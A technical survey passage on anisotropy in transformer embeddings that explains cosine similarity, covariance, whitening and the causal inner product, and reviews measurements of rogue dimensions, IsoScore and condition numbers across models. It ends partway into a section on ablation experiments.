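# Anisotropy, rogue dimensions and whitening in transformer embedding spaces

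## Cosine similarity, covariance and whitening in a language model

A transformer language model turns each piece of text into vectors, which are lists of several thousand numbers. Researchers usually judge whether a model treats two words or sentences as alike by computing the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If the vectors spread evenly over all directions, two unrelated words would have a cosine near 0. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured random pairs of vectors from inside 21 models and found average cosines as high as 0.99 in Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh,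 2019) had already reported almost perfect average similarity between random words in the last layer of GPT-2. If random pairs average 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between "dog" and "puppy" would make them less alike than two words picked at random. This uneven spread is called anisotropy. The most thorough correction for it is whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. The same operation underlies the causal inner product, a proposed way of measuring angles between the concepts a model represents.

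### From text to next-token probabilities

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) present the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models and explain it through left-to-right prediction. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token.

A transformer language model first looks up a stored vector for each token, then revises these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each token's vector a weighted combination of information from positions in the text (in a left-to-right model, only the token's own position and earlier ones), and a small neural network then transforms the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Because attention brings in the surrounding text, "dog" in a sentence about a dog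 running on a road and "dog" in a sentence about a dog with bacon on its back start from the same stored vector but end with different hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates.

For prediction, the hidden state that matters is the one at the last token after the last layer. Following Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write it λ(x), where x is the text so far; another name for it is the context embedding. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, about 32,000 of them in LLaMA-2. The dot product λ(x)ᵀγ(y) gives a score for token y, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

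P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′))

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1. If "queen" has a logit of 5 and "king" a logit of 3, the model gives "queen" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "king". The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every γ(y) does not change them.

Every dot product in this formula is between a hidden state and an unembedding vector. The formula doesn't include cosines between two hidden states or between two unembedding vectors. Researchers compute these cosines separately, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that they reflect similarity in meaning.

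### Length, angle, mean and covariance

For two vectors a and b with d coordinates each, the dot product aᵀb is the sum a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d. The norm ‖a‖ = √(aᵀa) is the length of a. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine:

cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors. For pairs of random vectors spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 when d is 4,096. An average of 0.99 is therefore far above what evenly spread vectors would produce.

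Two summaries of a collection of vectors explain most of the gap. One is the mean vector μ = E[h], the average of the vectors h. The other is the covariance matrix

Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ]

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes how to estimate the matrix by collecting many vectors, subtracting their average from each, multiplying each result by its own transpose to get a d × d matrix, and averaging those matrices. In Feucht's toy example, 800 points drawn with true variances of 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8 gave estimates of 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88. The matrix has only three distinct entries for two coordinates but more than eight million for a model with 4,096, so the amount of text used for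 the estimate matters.

A large mean vector alone is enough to push cosines towards 1. For two vectors drawn independently from the collection, the expected dot product is ‖μ‖², and the expected squared length of each is ‖μ‖² plus the total variance (the sum of the diagonal of Σ). When lengths do not vary much, the average cosine is therefore roughly ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + total variance). It reaches 0.99 when ‖μ‖² is 99 times the total variance, because each vector is then the shared mean plus a comparatively small deviation.

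The covariance matrix Σ can also distort cosines, even when the mean is zero. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction u that the matrix only stretches, so that Σu = su, where the number s is the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of Σ are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Together the eigenvalues form the covariance spectrum. If one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, most vectors lie close to a single line through the mean, and after the mean is subtracted, their cosines cluster near 1 and −1. The average cosine over random pairs can then be close to 0 even though hardly any pair has a cosine near 0, so the average is an incomplete measure of unevenness.

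The condition number of Σ, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how uneven its eigenvalues are. A high condition number can make the inverse Σ⁻¹, which whitening requires, unreliable. Inversion replaces each eigenvalue s with 1/s, so a direction with very little variance gets a very large weight, and any error in estimating that variance is amplified. Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, encounters this problem with a related matrix, which holds the cosine similarities between the texts of psychometric test items under the embedding model MiniLM. Its condition number is 132, and inverting it amplifies estimation error along the directions with small eigenvalues.

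### Centering, standardization and whitening

Centering replaces each vector h with h − μ, where μ is the mean of the collection. Adding the same vector t to every h also adds t to μ, so h − μ does not change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosines computed after centering can therefore stay the same under shifts that would change the raw cosines. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* centered vectors before comparing them, because random pairs had an average cosine of at least 0.74 even in the most evenly spread layer of the three models it examined.

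Standardization here means centering the vectors and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has variance 1, but correlations between coordinates remain.

Whitening removes the correlations as well. It multiplies the vectors, usually after centering, by a square matrix W chosen so that the covariance of z = W(h − μ) is the identity matrix I. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, note that centering is optional because subtracting a constant doesn't change any variance. Centering does change cosines, however, because the angle between two vectors depends on the origin.

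Some work replaces Σ with the uncentered matrix E[hhᵀ], which equals Σ + μμᵀ. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes the covariance this way. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) lists the method based on this matrix separately from whitening with the centered covariance. The two give very different results when the mean is large, as it is in many transformers.

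Which matrices W whiten? The covariance of z is WΣWᵀ, so the requirement is

WΣWᵀ = I

Assume that Σ has an inverse. W must then have one too, and multiplying by W⁻¹ on the left and by (Wᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives Σ = W⁻¹(Wᵀ)⁻¹ = (WᵀW)⁻¹. Inverting both sides yields

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Each step is reversible, so a matrix W whitens exactly when WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. This equation has many solutions. Let Σ^(−1/2) be the symmetric matrix with the same eigenvectors as Σ and with each eigenvalue s replaced by 1/√s, and let Q be any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Then W = QΣ^(−1/2) is a solution, because QᵀQ = I and the two remaining factors of Σ^(−1/2) multiply to Σ⁻¹. Every solution has this form, so the covariance matrix determines the whitening matrix only up to the choice of Q.

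For similarity scores the leftover freedom is harmless. Take two centered vectors a and b. After whitening, their dot product is

(Wa)ᵀ(Wb) = aᵀWᵀWb = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

W has dropped out. The squared lengths become aᵀΣ⁻¹a and bᵀΣ⁻¹b by the same step, and the whitened cosine is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a · bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

whichever whitening matrix one picks. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, reach the same conclusion by starting from one set of whitened embeddings and rotating it: the inner products stay the same, and so does performance on any task that relies on them.

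PCA whitening and ZCA whitening are two choices of W. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of Σ, and S the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. PCA (principal component analysis) whitening uses W = S^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which rotates the data onto the eigenvectors and rescales each new coordinate to variance 1. ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening then rotates back to the original axes, which gives W = US^(−1/2)Uᵀ = Σ^(−1/2). Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the centered originals in total squared distance. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a study of code search, calls it the most appropriate choice for embedding spaces on similar grounds. This advantage matters for reading individual coordinates but not for computing cosines, which the final rotation doesn't change. Yamagiwa and colleagues instead rotate whitened word vectors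 to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible, and find that "ferrari" then scores high on one axis for cars and another for Italian things.

The usual safeguard against small eigenvalues is to add a small constant to all eigenvalues before inverting. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes the whitened cosine between two directions at each layer of a model, using a covariance matrix estimated from 600 hidden states plus 0.001 times the identity. A centered covariance matrix built from 600 vectors has at most 599 nonzero eigenvalues. In a space with more dimensions than that, the matrix has no inverse until the constant is added, and the constant alone sets the scale along the directions with zero eigenvalues. The resulting scores depend on the constant, although they are still unaffected by the rotation Q.

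### A two-vector example

Suppose that the vectors have two coordinates and the covariance matrix Σ = diag(100, 1). The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1; the two are uncorrelated, and the condition number is 100. Take the centered vectors a = (10, 1) and b = (10, −1). Their dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each has squared length 101, so

cos(a, b) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

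The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) look almost identical, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. Whitening with W = diag(1/10, 1) turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Each vector lies one standard deviation from the mean along both axes, so after whitening their agreement on the first axis cancels their disagreement on the second.

Standardization would have done the same here because the coordinates were already uncorrelated. Rotating the whole collection by 45 degrees changes the vectors to roughly (6.4, 7.8) and (7.8, 6.4), and the covariance matrix then has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. The two coordinates now have equal variance, so standardization divides both by the same number and leaves the cosine at 0.98, while whitening still brings it to 0. How much standardization achieves therefore depends on whether the dominant directions line up with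 single coordinates.

The mean can distort cosine similarity even more. With the first covariance matrix and a mean of (50, 50), the vectors (60, 51) and (40, 49) have a raw cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the mean gives (10, 1) and (−10, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

The result of 0 is not necessarily the true similarity of a and b. Whitening treats a difference of one standard deviation as equally important in every direction. This is sensible if the low-variance coordinate carries a distinction in meaning, but harmful if it carries noise, because whitening magnifies that noise tenfold relative to the first coordinate. The covariance matrix can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires tests against human judgments or model behavior.

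There is still an argument for whitening that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Rotating or uniformly scaling the space preserves cosines, as Yao and colleagues note, but other invertible linear maps can change them without changing the network's output. Cain demonstrated this on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits by multiplying its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer's weights. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Whitened cosines stay the same under any invertible linear map, because if every h becomes Ah, the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the factors of A cancel in aᵀΣ⁻¹b. However, they depend on the collection of vectors used to compute Σ.

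### Two covariance matrices

A language model has at least two collections of vectors whose covariance can be used for whitening, and researchers have used both. Feucht notes that LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from hidden states, uses the covariance of hidden states over many inputs, whereas Park and colleagues use the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

The covariance of hidden states describes how a model's internal vectors vary from one context to another. It differs between layers and depends on the texts chosen. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), for example, estimates it from 114,688 positions in web text. This is the matrix to use for judging whether two hidden states are close, relative to how much hidden states vary across the text the model usually processes.

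The covariance of unembedding vectors, Cov(γ), describes how these vectors vary across the vocabulary. One can compute it exactly from the model's weights, without any text. Park and colleagues give every token equal weight, so a rare word fragment counts as much as "the". They avoid sampling words from natural text because concepts that can vary independently, such as French versus English and male versus female, may be correlated there. Their causal inner product, γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, is the dot product after whitening with Cov(γ).

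Whitening the unembedding vectors γ does not whiten the hidden states λ. Suppose Cov(γ) = diag(100, 1). Whitening divides the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by 10. Keeping the logits λᵀγ unchanged then requires multiplying the first coordinate of every hidden state by 10. If the hidden states already varied most along that coordinate, this makes their variance more uneven.

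## Measurements of how hidden states and unembedding vectors are spread

Researchers first measured uneven spread in static word embeddings, which assign each word one vector regardless of context. They later found a much stronger effect in the hidden states of transformers, and most of it came from a few coordinates. Measurements of unembedding vectors, whose covariance is used in the causal inner product, are fewer and more recent.

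### Static word vectors

*The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) examines vectors from skip-gram, a word2vec training method. Skip-gram learns two vectors per word, a word vector and a context vector. When two words occur close together in the training text, it pulls the word vector of one towards the context vector of the other. It also pushes that word vector away from the context vectors of a few randomly drawn words, called negative samples. Users usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors.

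Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words from Wikipedia. They took 100 words from each of four frequency bands and computed the dot product of each word's vector with the average of all 400 vectors. Every dot product was large and positive, whereas about half would be negative if the vectors were spread evenly. Almost all dot products between word vectors and context vectors were negative. Mimno and Thompson concluded that the word vectors occupy a narrow cone and that the context vectors point the opposite way.

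GloVe, a similar method, did not produce this pattern. Its rare words pointed away from the mean, and its context vectors pointed the same way as its word vectors. When Mimno and Thompson raised the number of negative samples in skip-gram from 1 to 15, the word vectors aligned more strongly with their mean. Ten random starting points gave indistinguishable results. The cone therefore comes from skip-gram's training objective and is not common to all word vectors.

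The width of such a cone can be calculated from the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. If every vector is scaled to length 1 and their average has length m, the average cosine is m² between random pairs and m between a vector and the mean direction. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured an average pairwise cosine of 0.13 for published word2vec vectors with 300 coordinates. Their average cosine with the mean direction is therefore √0.13 ≈ 0.36, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees. This cone is wide, but the vectors are still far from evenly spread. Cosines between evenly spread vectors and a fixed direction would average 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. For an average pairwise cosine of 0.99, the angle with the mean direction is less than 6 degrees.

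Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found two kinds of shared structure in published word vectors, including those from word2vec and GloVe. The vectors had a mean well away from zero, and about ten of their 300 principal directions carried far more variance than the rest. To measure how evenly the vectors spread, Mu and Viswanath used the partition function

Z(c) = Σ_w exp(cᵀw)

where c is a vector of length 1 and the sum runs over the vectors w of all N words in the vocabulary. If the vectors spread evenly, Z(c) is nearly the same for every direction c, and its smallest value divided by its largest is close to 1. Expanding the exponential shows what pulls this ratio down:

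Z(c) = N + N cᵀμ + ½ Σ_w (cᵀw)² + …

The second term depends on the mean vector μ, and the third depends on how far the vectors extend along c, which includes their variance. A low ratio can therefore come from a large mean, a few high-variance directions, or both. Mu and Viswanath's correction removes both by subtracting the mean and then deleting the top few principal directions.

### Average cosine and variance across layers

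Ethayarajh measured vectors computed in context, instead of stored word vectors, in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and ELMo is an older network with recurrent layers. The input sentences came from the SemEval text-similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words recur in different sentences. Ethayarajh excluded words with fewer than five distinct contexts and, for each layer, computed the average cosine between the vectors of 1,000 randomly sampled word occurrences.

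In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. An average of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees from the mean direction, by the conversion above. BERT's averages also rose with depth, although its second-to-last layer was far more anisotropic than its last. Only ELMo's input layer, which computes a word's vector from its characters alone, had an average near 0.

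Ethayarajh then subtracted these random-pair averages from each word's self-similarity, the average cosine between its hidden states in different sentences, to measure how much of that similarity is specific to the word. In GPT-2's last layer the difference was almost zero, so two occurrences of the same word were hardly more alike than two random words. Ethayarajh concluded that these hidden states depend almost entirely on context. However, subtracting a baseline does not change which coordinates determine the cosine, and the result no longer held in a later test that removed the most influential coordinates.

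The average cosine also does not directly measure variance. In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) measured variance in BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and ELECTRA, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They ran the models on texts annotated with word senses and computed how much of the variance lay along the top ten principal directions.

- In BERT, the top ten directions held only 17 to 24% of the variance.
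- In GPT-2, they held up to 97%, most of it along a single direction in layers 3 to 8.
- XLNet's variance was less concentrated until the last layer, where one direction held 66.1%.

GPT-2's variance was most concentrated in its middle layers, while Ethayarajh found the highest average cosine in its last layer, so the two measures rank its layers differently. Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference between models to the direction of training, because GPT-2 and XLNet predict words in sequence while BERT and ELECTRA use the text on both sides. But with two models of each kind, other differences between them could explain the result equally well.

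### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the high average cosines come from the whole space or from a few coordinates. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) to the cosine similarity of u and v. Averaging this term over random pairs of vectors and dividing by the average cosine similarity gives the coordinate's share. In a model with 768 coordinates that all contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

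Timkey and van Schijndel computed each coordinate's share of the average cosine similarity in BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and RoBERTa. They used 85,000 tokens from randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128 tokens, and sampled 500,000 random pairs. One coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine in layer 11 of XLNet and 88.4% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates together accounted for 97%. The largest share for any coordinate in the published word2vec vectors was 3.1%.

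These coordinates lie far from zero. The dominant one in XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the mean over all the others was −0.08. Timkey and van Schijndel called such coordinates rogue dimensions. They concluded that the cone lies along one or a few axes and that anisotropy is not a global property of the space. In their account, the whole space looks narrow because cosine similarity is so sensitive to those axes.

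When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the average cosine, it fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models. They also repeated Ethayarajh's self-similarity analysis without these coordinates and found that occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random pairs in every layer, including the last layer of GPT-2. The near-total dependence on context that Ethayarajh had reported was largely an effect of a few coordinates.

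Judging by the shares, GPT-2's input layer is the one exception. Its average cosine was 0.484, but the largest coordinate supplied only 5.4% of that. Any five coordinates could therefore supply at most about a quarter of the total, and removing them should leave an average of roughly 0.36 or higher. This conflicts with the stated maximum of 0.25 unless that maximum excludes the input layer. Either way, the moderate anisotropy of GPT-2's input vectors is spread over many coordinates, much like that of skip-gram vectors.

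The choice of tokens also affects the averages. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens from different sequences had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions. A sample of many short sequences contains a higher proportion of first tokens than a sample of a few long ones, so it can make the same model look more anisotropic.

### A large mean and a large variance

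A coordinate can dominate the average cosine without determining which pairs of vectors are more alike than others. Suppose vectors have 100 coordinates, 99 of which are independent standard normal variables.

In the first case, the last coordinate always equals 20. It adds 20 × 20 = 400 to every dot product, and the squared length of each vector averages 400 + 99 = 499, so the expected cosine is about 400/499 ≈ 0.80. Centering sets the last coordinate of every vector to 0 and lowers the expected cosine to 0.

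In the second case, the last coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The expected cosine is 0 because the product of two such values is as often negative as positive. But individual cosines vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.56, compared with 0.10 for the other 99 coordinates alone. A pair's cosine depends almost entirely on how large its two values on the last coordinate are and whether they have the same sign. Centering changes nothing, since the mean is already 0. Dividing the coordinate by its standard deviation of 20 stops it from dominating the cosine.

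To find out which case resembles real models, Timkey and van Schijndel computed the cosines of their sampled pairs twice, once with all coordinates and once without the largest contributors. They then computed the squared correlation r² between the two sets of cosines. An r² near 1 means the remaining coordinates largely preserve the pattern of which pairs are more alike, and one near 0 means this pattern came from the removed coordinates.

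| Vectors | Average cosine | Share of the largest coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |
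| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 |

In layer 11 of BERT, the cosines of word pairs computed with and without one of the 768 coordinates have an r² of 0.046, so ranking pairs by cosine there mostly ranks them by that coordinate. The average cosine in that layer is only 0.506. GPT-2's last layer has a much higher average, 0.885, but removing one coordinate leaves an r² of 0.819, and removing three lowers it to 0.232. Cosine can therefore depend almost entirely on one coordinate even when the average cosine is moderate. Timkey and van Schijndel also report values for removing five coordinates, but in every transformer layer these match the values for removing three to three decimal places. One set is probably a copy of the other, so the results for a single coordinate are safer evidence.

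A low r² does not prove that the removed coordinate has a large variance, because removing a large constant coordinate can also lower r². The cosine divides by the lengths of the vectors, so in the first case above, a vector whose other 99 coordinates happen to be small lies closer to the shared axis and has higher cosines with everything. Timkey and van Schijndel are therefore only partly right that a large constant coordinate would raise every cosine without affecting the differences between pairs. The calculated r² after removing the constant coordinate is about 0.6, compared with less than 0.01 in the second case.

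Euclidean distance helps to tell whether a coordinate dominates cosines because of a large mean or a high variance, since a constant coordinate cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the removal test with Euclidean distances, removing the coordinates with the highest variance. In BERT's last layer, removing one left an r² of 0.990, so no single coordinate had enough variance to control distances. This suggests that the dominant coordinate distorts cosines mainly through its large mean. The last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet resemble the high-variance case, since their rogue dimensions vary exceptionally widely and one to three coordinates still determined the differences between cosines after Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the mean.

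The split by coordinate depends on the choice of axes, as standardization does. Rotating all the hidden states would spread a dominant coordinate's contribution over many coordinates, so the largest share might be small. The split is informative for these models because their extreme directions happen to line up with single coordinates. Bihani and Rayz used principal directions, which do not depend on that alignment.

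### Clusters, drift and the choice of metric

Other researchers have questioned whether a cone is the right description. Cai and colleagues, in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), used principal component analysis to reduce hidden states to three dimensions. According to Timkey and van Schijndel, Cai and colleagues found both cones and isolated clusters that are isotropic inside. Vectors in a cluster share an offset from the origin, which raises their cosine similarities. Subtracting the cluster's mean removes that offset and can reveal an even spread within the cluster.

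Clusters can also make the average cosine misleadingly low, because two tight clusters on opposite sides of the origin give cosines near 1 and −1 that cancel out. Bihani and Rayz observed something similar in ELECTRA, whose hidden states had a low average cosine because they formed dense but separate regions. Centering and whitening don't properly correct for this when they use one mean and one covariance matrix for the whole collection, because the distance between clusters then counts as ordinary variance.

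*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) raises a different objection to the cone, arguing that the embeddings of transformer language models drift together in common directions during training. A round cloud of vectors that has moved far from the origin takes up a small angle when seen from there, so it looks like a narrow cone, but subtracting the mean restores an even spread. In a true cone, the vectors fan out from the origin at many different lengths, and they still vary most along the cone's axis after centering.

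The average cosine can't settle this dispute, because subtracting the mean makes the average dot product of independently drawn vectors zero. The average cosine therefore usually drops close to 0 whether or not the centered vectors are evenly spread. The removal tests are more informative, and their results suggest that drift accounts for much of the unevenness in BERT's last layer but not for the rogue dimensions in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

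Rudman and colleagues introduced IsoScore in 2022 as a replacement for the average cosine. It uses only the eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d of the covariance matrix. Their definition compares the list of eigenvalues, after rescaling, with a list of equal values, and it simplifies to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), where k = (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

The number k can be read as the effective number of directions the vectors use. The score is 1 when all eigenvalues are equal (k = d) and 0 when a single direction holds all the variance (k = 1). Rotating the vectors does not change IsoScore, and neither does shifting their mean, because the covariance matrix does not depend on the mean.

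The condition number of a centered covariance matrix also doesn't depend on the mean. The two cases with 100 coordinates show how much the three measures can disagree.

| Measure | Last coordinate always 20 | Last coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.80 | 0 |
| IsoScore | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| Condition number | infinite | 400 |

By average cosine, the first collection is highly anisotropic and the second is perfectly isotropic, but IsoScore is higher for the first. The first collection's condition number is infinite because its constant coordinate has no variance. IsoScore doesn't account for the mean, which matters when comparing raw cosines. It is also barely affected by the small eigenvalues, which matter most for whitening.

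*Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number to measure the anisotropy of hidden states in models from the OPT, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The paper derives this measure from the ratio of the largest to the smallest value of the partition function Z(c). For centered vectors, the expansion gives a ratio of roughly (1 + ½s_max) / (1 + ½s_min), where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The paper then replaces this with the condition number, s_max / s_min. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, the first formula gives about 1.5 and the second gives 1,000, so the condition number doesn't approximate the ratio that Mu and Viswanath used.

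Zang and colleagues' main empirical result is that models with more compressed hidden states also have higher condition numbers. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. The paper measures compression as −½ Σᵢ log sᵢ, so very small eigenvalues raise both the compression score and the condition number.

### Unembedding matrices and input tables in newer models

Researchers whiten the unembedding vectors γ as well as hidden states. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) is the widest survey of the unembedding vectors and reports condition numbers for 18 models. These range from about 2,600 for Qwen3-0.6B to about 284,000 for Mistral-7B. The Llama models fall between 14,000 and 27,000, and both Gemma 2 models are at 160,000.

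In Mistral-7B, whitening with such a matrix would magnify the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, and any error in it, about 530 times relative to the direction with the largest (the square root of the eigenvalue ratio, 284,000). In Qwen3-0.6B, the factor is about 50.

The matrix behind these numbers differs slightly from the covariance matrix in Park and colleagues' causal inner product. Acharya and colleagues average γγᵀ over the tokens of one language without subtracting the mean, then add a small multiple of the identity matrix. Keeping the mean raises the top eigenvalue to at least ‖μ‖², whereas adding a constant to all eigenvalues lowers the condition number. They do not state which constant they used for the published condition numbers, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates for the centered covariance.

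The figures Acharya and colleagues report don't support their claim that the range in condition numbers comes mainly from vocabulary size. Mistral-7B and JetMoE-8B both have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, but their condition numbers are 284,000 and 3,700. The five Qwen2.5 models all have a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, and their condition numbers range from 4,200 to 29,000. The number of coordinates doesn't explain the pattern either, since the 7B Qwen2.5 model has a higher condition number than the 14B model, which has more coordinates.

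A condition number depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and most of the others differ by much less. Acharya and colleagues also report how much variance lies in the top and bottom tenth of the directions for eight models. In Mistral-7B, the top tenth holds 31.3% and the bottom tenth 1.5%. The average variance per direction is therefore about 21 times higher in the top tenth, although the largest eigenvalue is 284,000 times the smallest. Across the eight models, the top tenth holds between 26% and 40% of the variance. By comparison, Bihani and Rayz found up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2's hidden states in just ten of the 768 directions (1.3%).

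*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared six recent models but measured a different matrix, the input embedding table. This table holds the vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
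| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan concludes that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. That figure is the ratio of the lengths of the mean vectors of GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.2-1B. It leaves out SmolLM2-135M, whose mean vector is six times as long as Llama's. More seriously, the length of the mean vector depends on the scale of the table. Multiplying every vector by 100 makes the mean 100 times longer but leaves the cosines between vectors unchanged.

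GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth of the six by average cosine. Its input vectors are unusually long but not unusually concentrated in one direction. The average cosine divides the squared length of the mean vector by the typical squared length of the vectors, so a mean vector of length 21.99 and an average cosine of 0.05 imply a typical length of about 98. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B imply a length of about 1. SmolLM2-135M is the anisotropic model in this group.

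Some of these results also apply to unembedding vectors. Many smaller models are tied, meaning they use one table both to look up input tokens and to compute logits. Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and SmolLM2-135M are tied, so their rows describe both sets of vectors. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B store two separate tables, and Shravan's figures for them cover only the input tables. Shravan also lists GPT-OSS-120B as tied, but this is doubtful, so its row is best read as describing the input table alone. None of the six rows describes hidden states, so the average cosine of 0.02 in Qwen3-32B's input table is compatible with the 0.99 that Holmström and colleagues measured for hidden states in the smaller Qwen3-8B.

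An even spread doesn't guarantee that cosines between stored vectors track meaning. Shravan centered each table and looked up the five nearest neighbors of 20 words. In DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has the lowest average cosine of the six models, all five neighbors of "run" were variants of "run" with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation. Across all models and words, about half of the neighbors were such variants. The share was about two thirds in the two groups of words unaffected by a problem with words split into several tokens.

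Llama-3.2-1B appears in both surveys, and because its input and output embeddings are tied, both describe essentially the same matrix. Its average cosine of 0.13 means that the mean vector accounts for about 13% of the average squared length. If the other 87% were spread evenly over the 2,048 directions, each would hold about 0.04%, and the uncentered matrix would have a condition number of roughly 300. Acharya and colleagues report 14,000, which is nearly 50 times higher. That difference must come mostly from uneven variance, which subtracting the mean would not remove.

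## Ablation experiments on the extreme dimensions

Cosines between hidden states can depend almost entirely on one to three coordinates, but this doesn't show whether the model needs those coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel switched them off one at a time in GPT-2 and XLNet, and the models' predictions barely changed. Other experiments seem to contradict this. Switching off two of BERT's 768 coordinates badly damages the model, and switching off 38 of the 5,120 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reduces its accuracy by a third. The experiments remove different coordinates, in different layers, and measure the damage differently.

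### How ablation works

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace part of a network's internal state with a fixed value, usually zero, run the rest of the computation as normal, and compare the output with the intact model's.

Setting coordinate i of the last layer's hidden state λ to zero lowers the logit λᵀγ(y) of a token y by λᵢγᵢ(y). If γᵢ(y) is the same for every token, the probabilities don't change, however large λᵢ is. A coordinate can therefore dominate the cosine between hidden states without affecting predictions.

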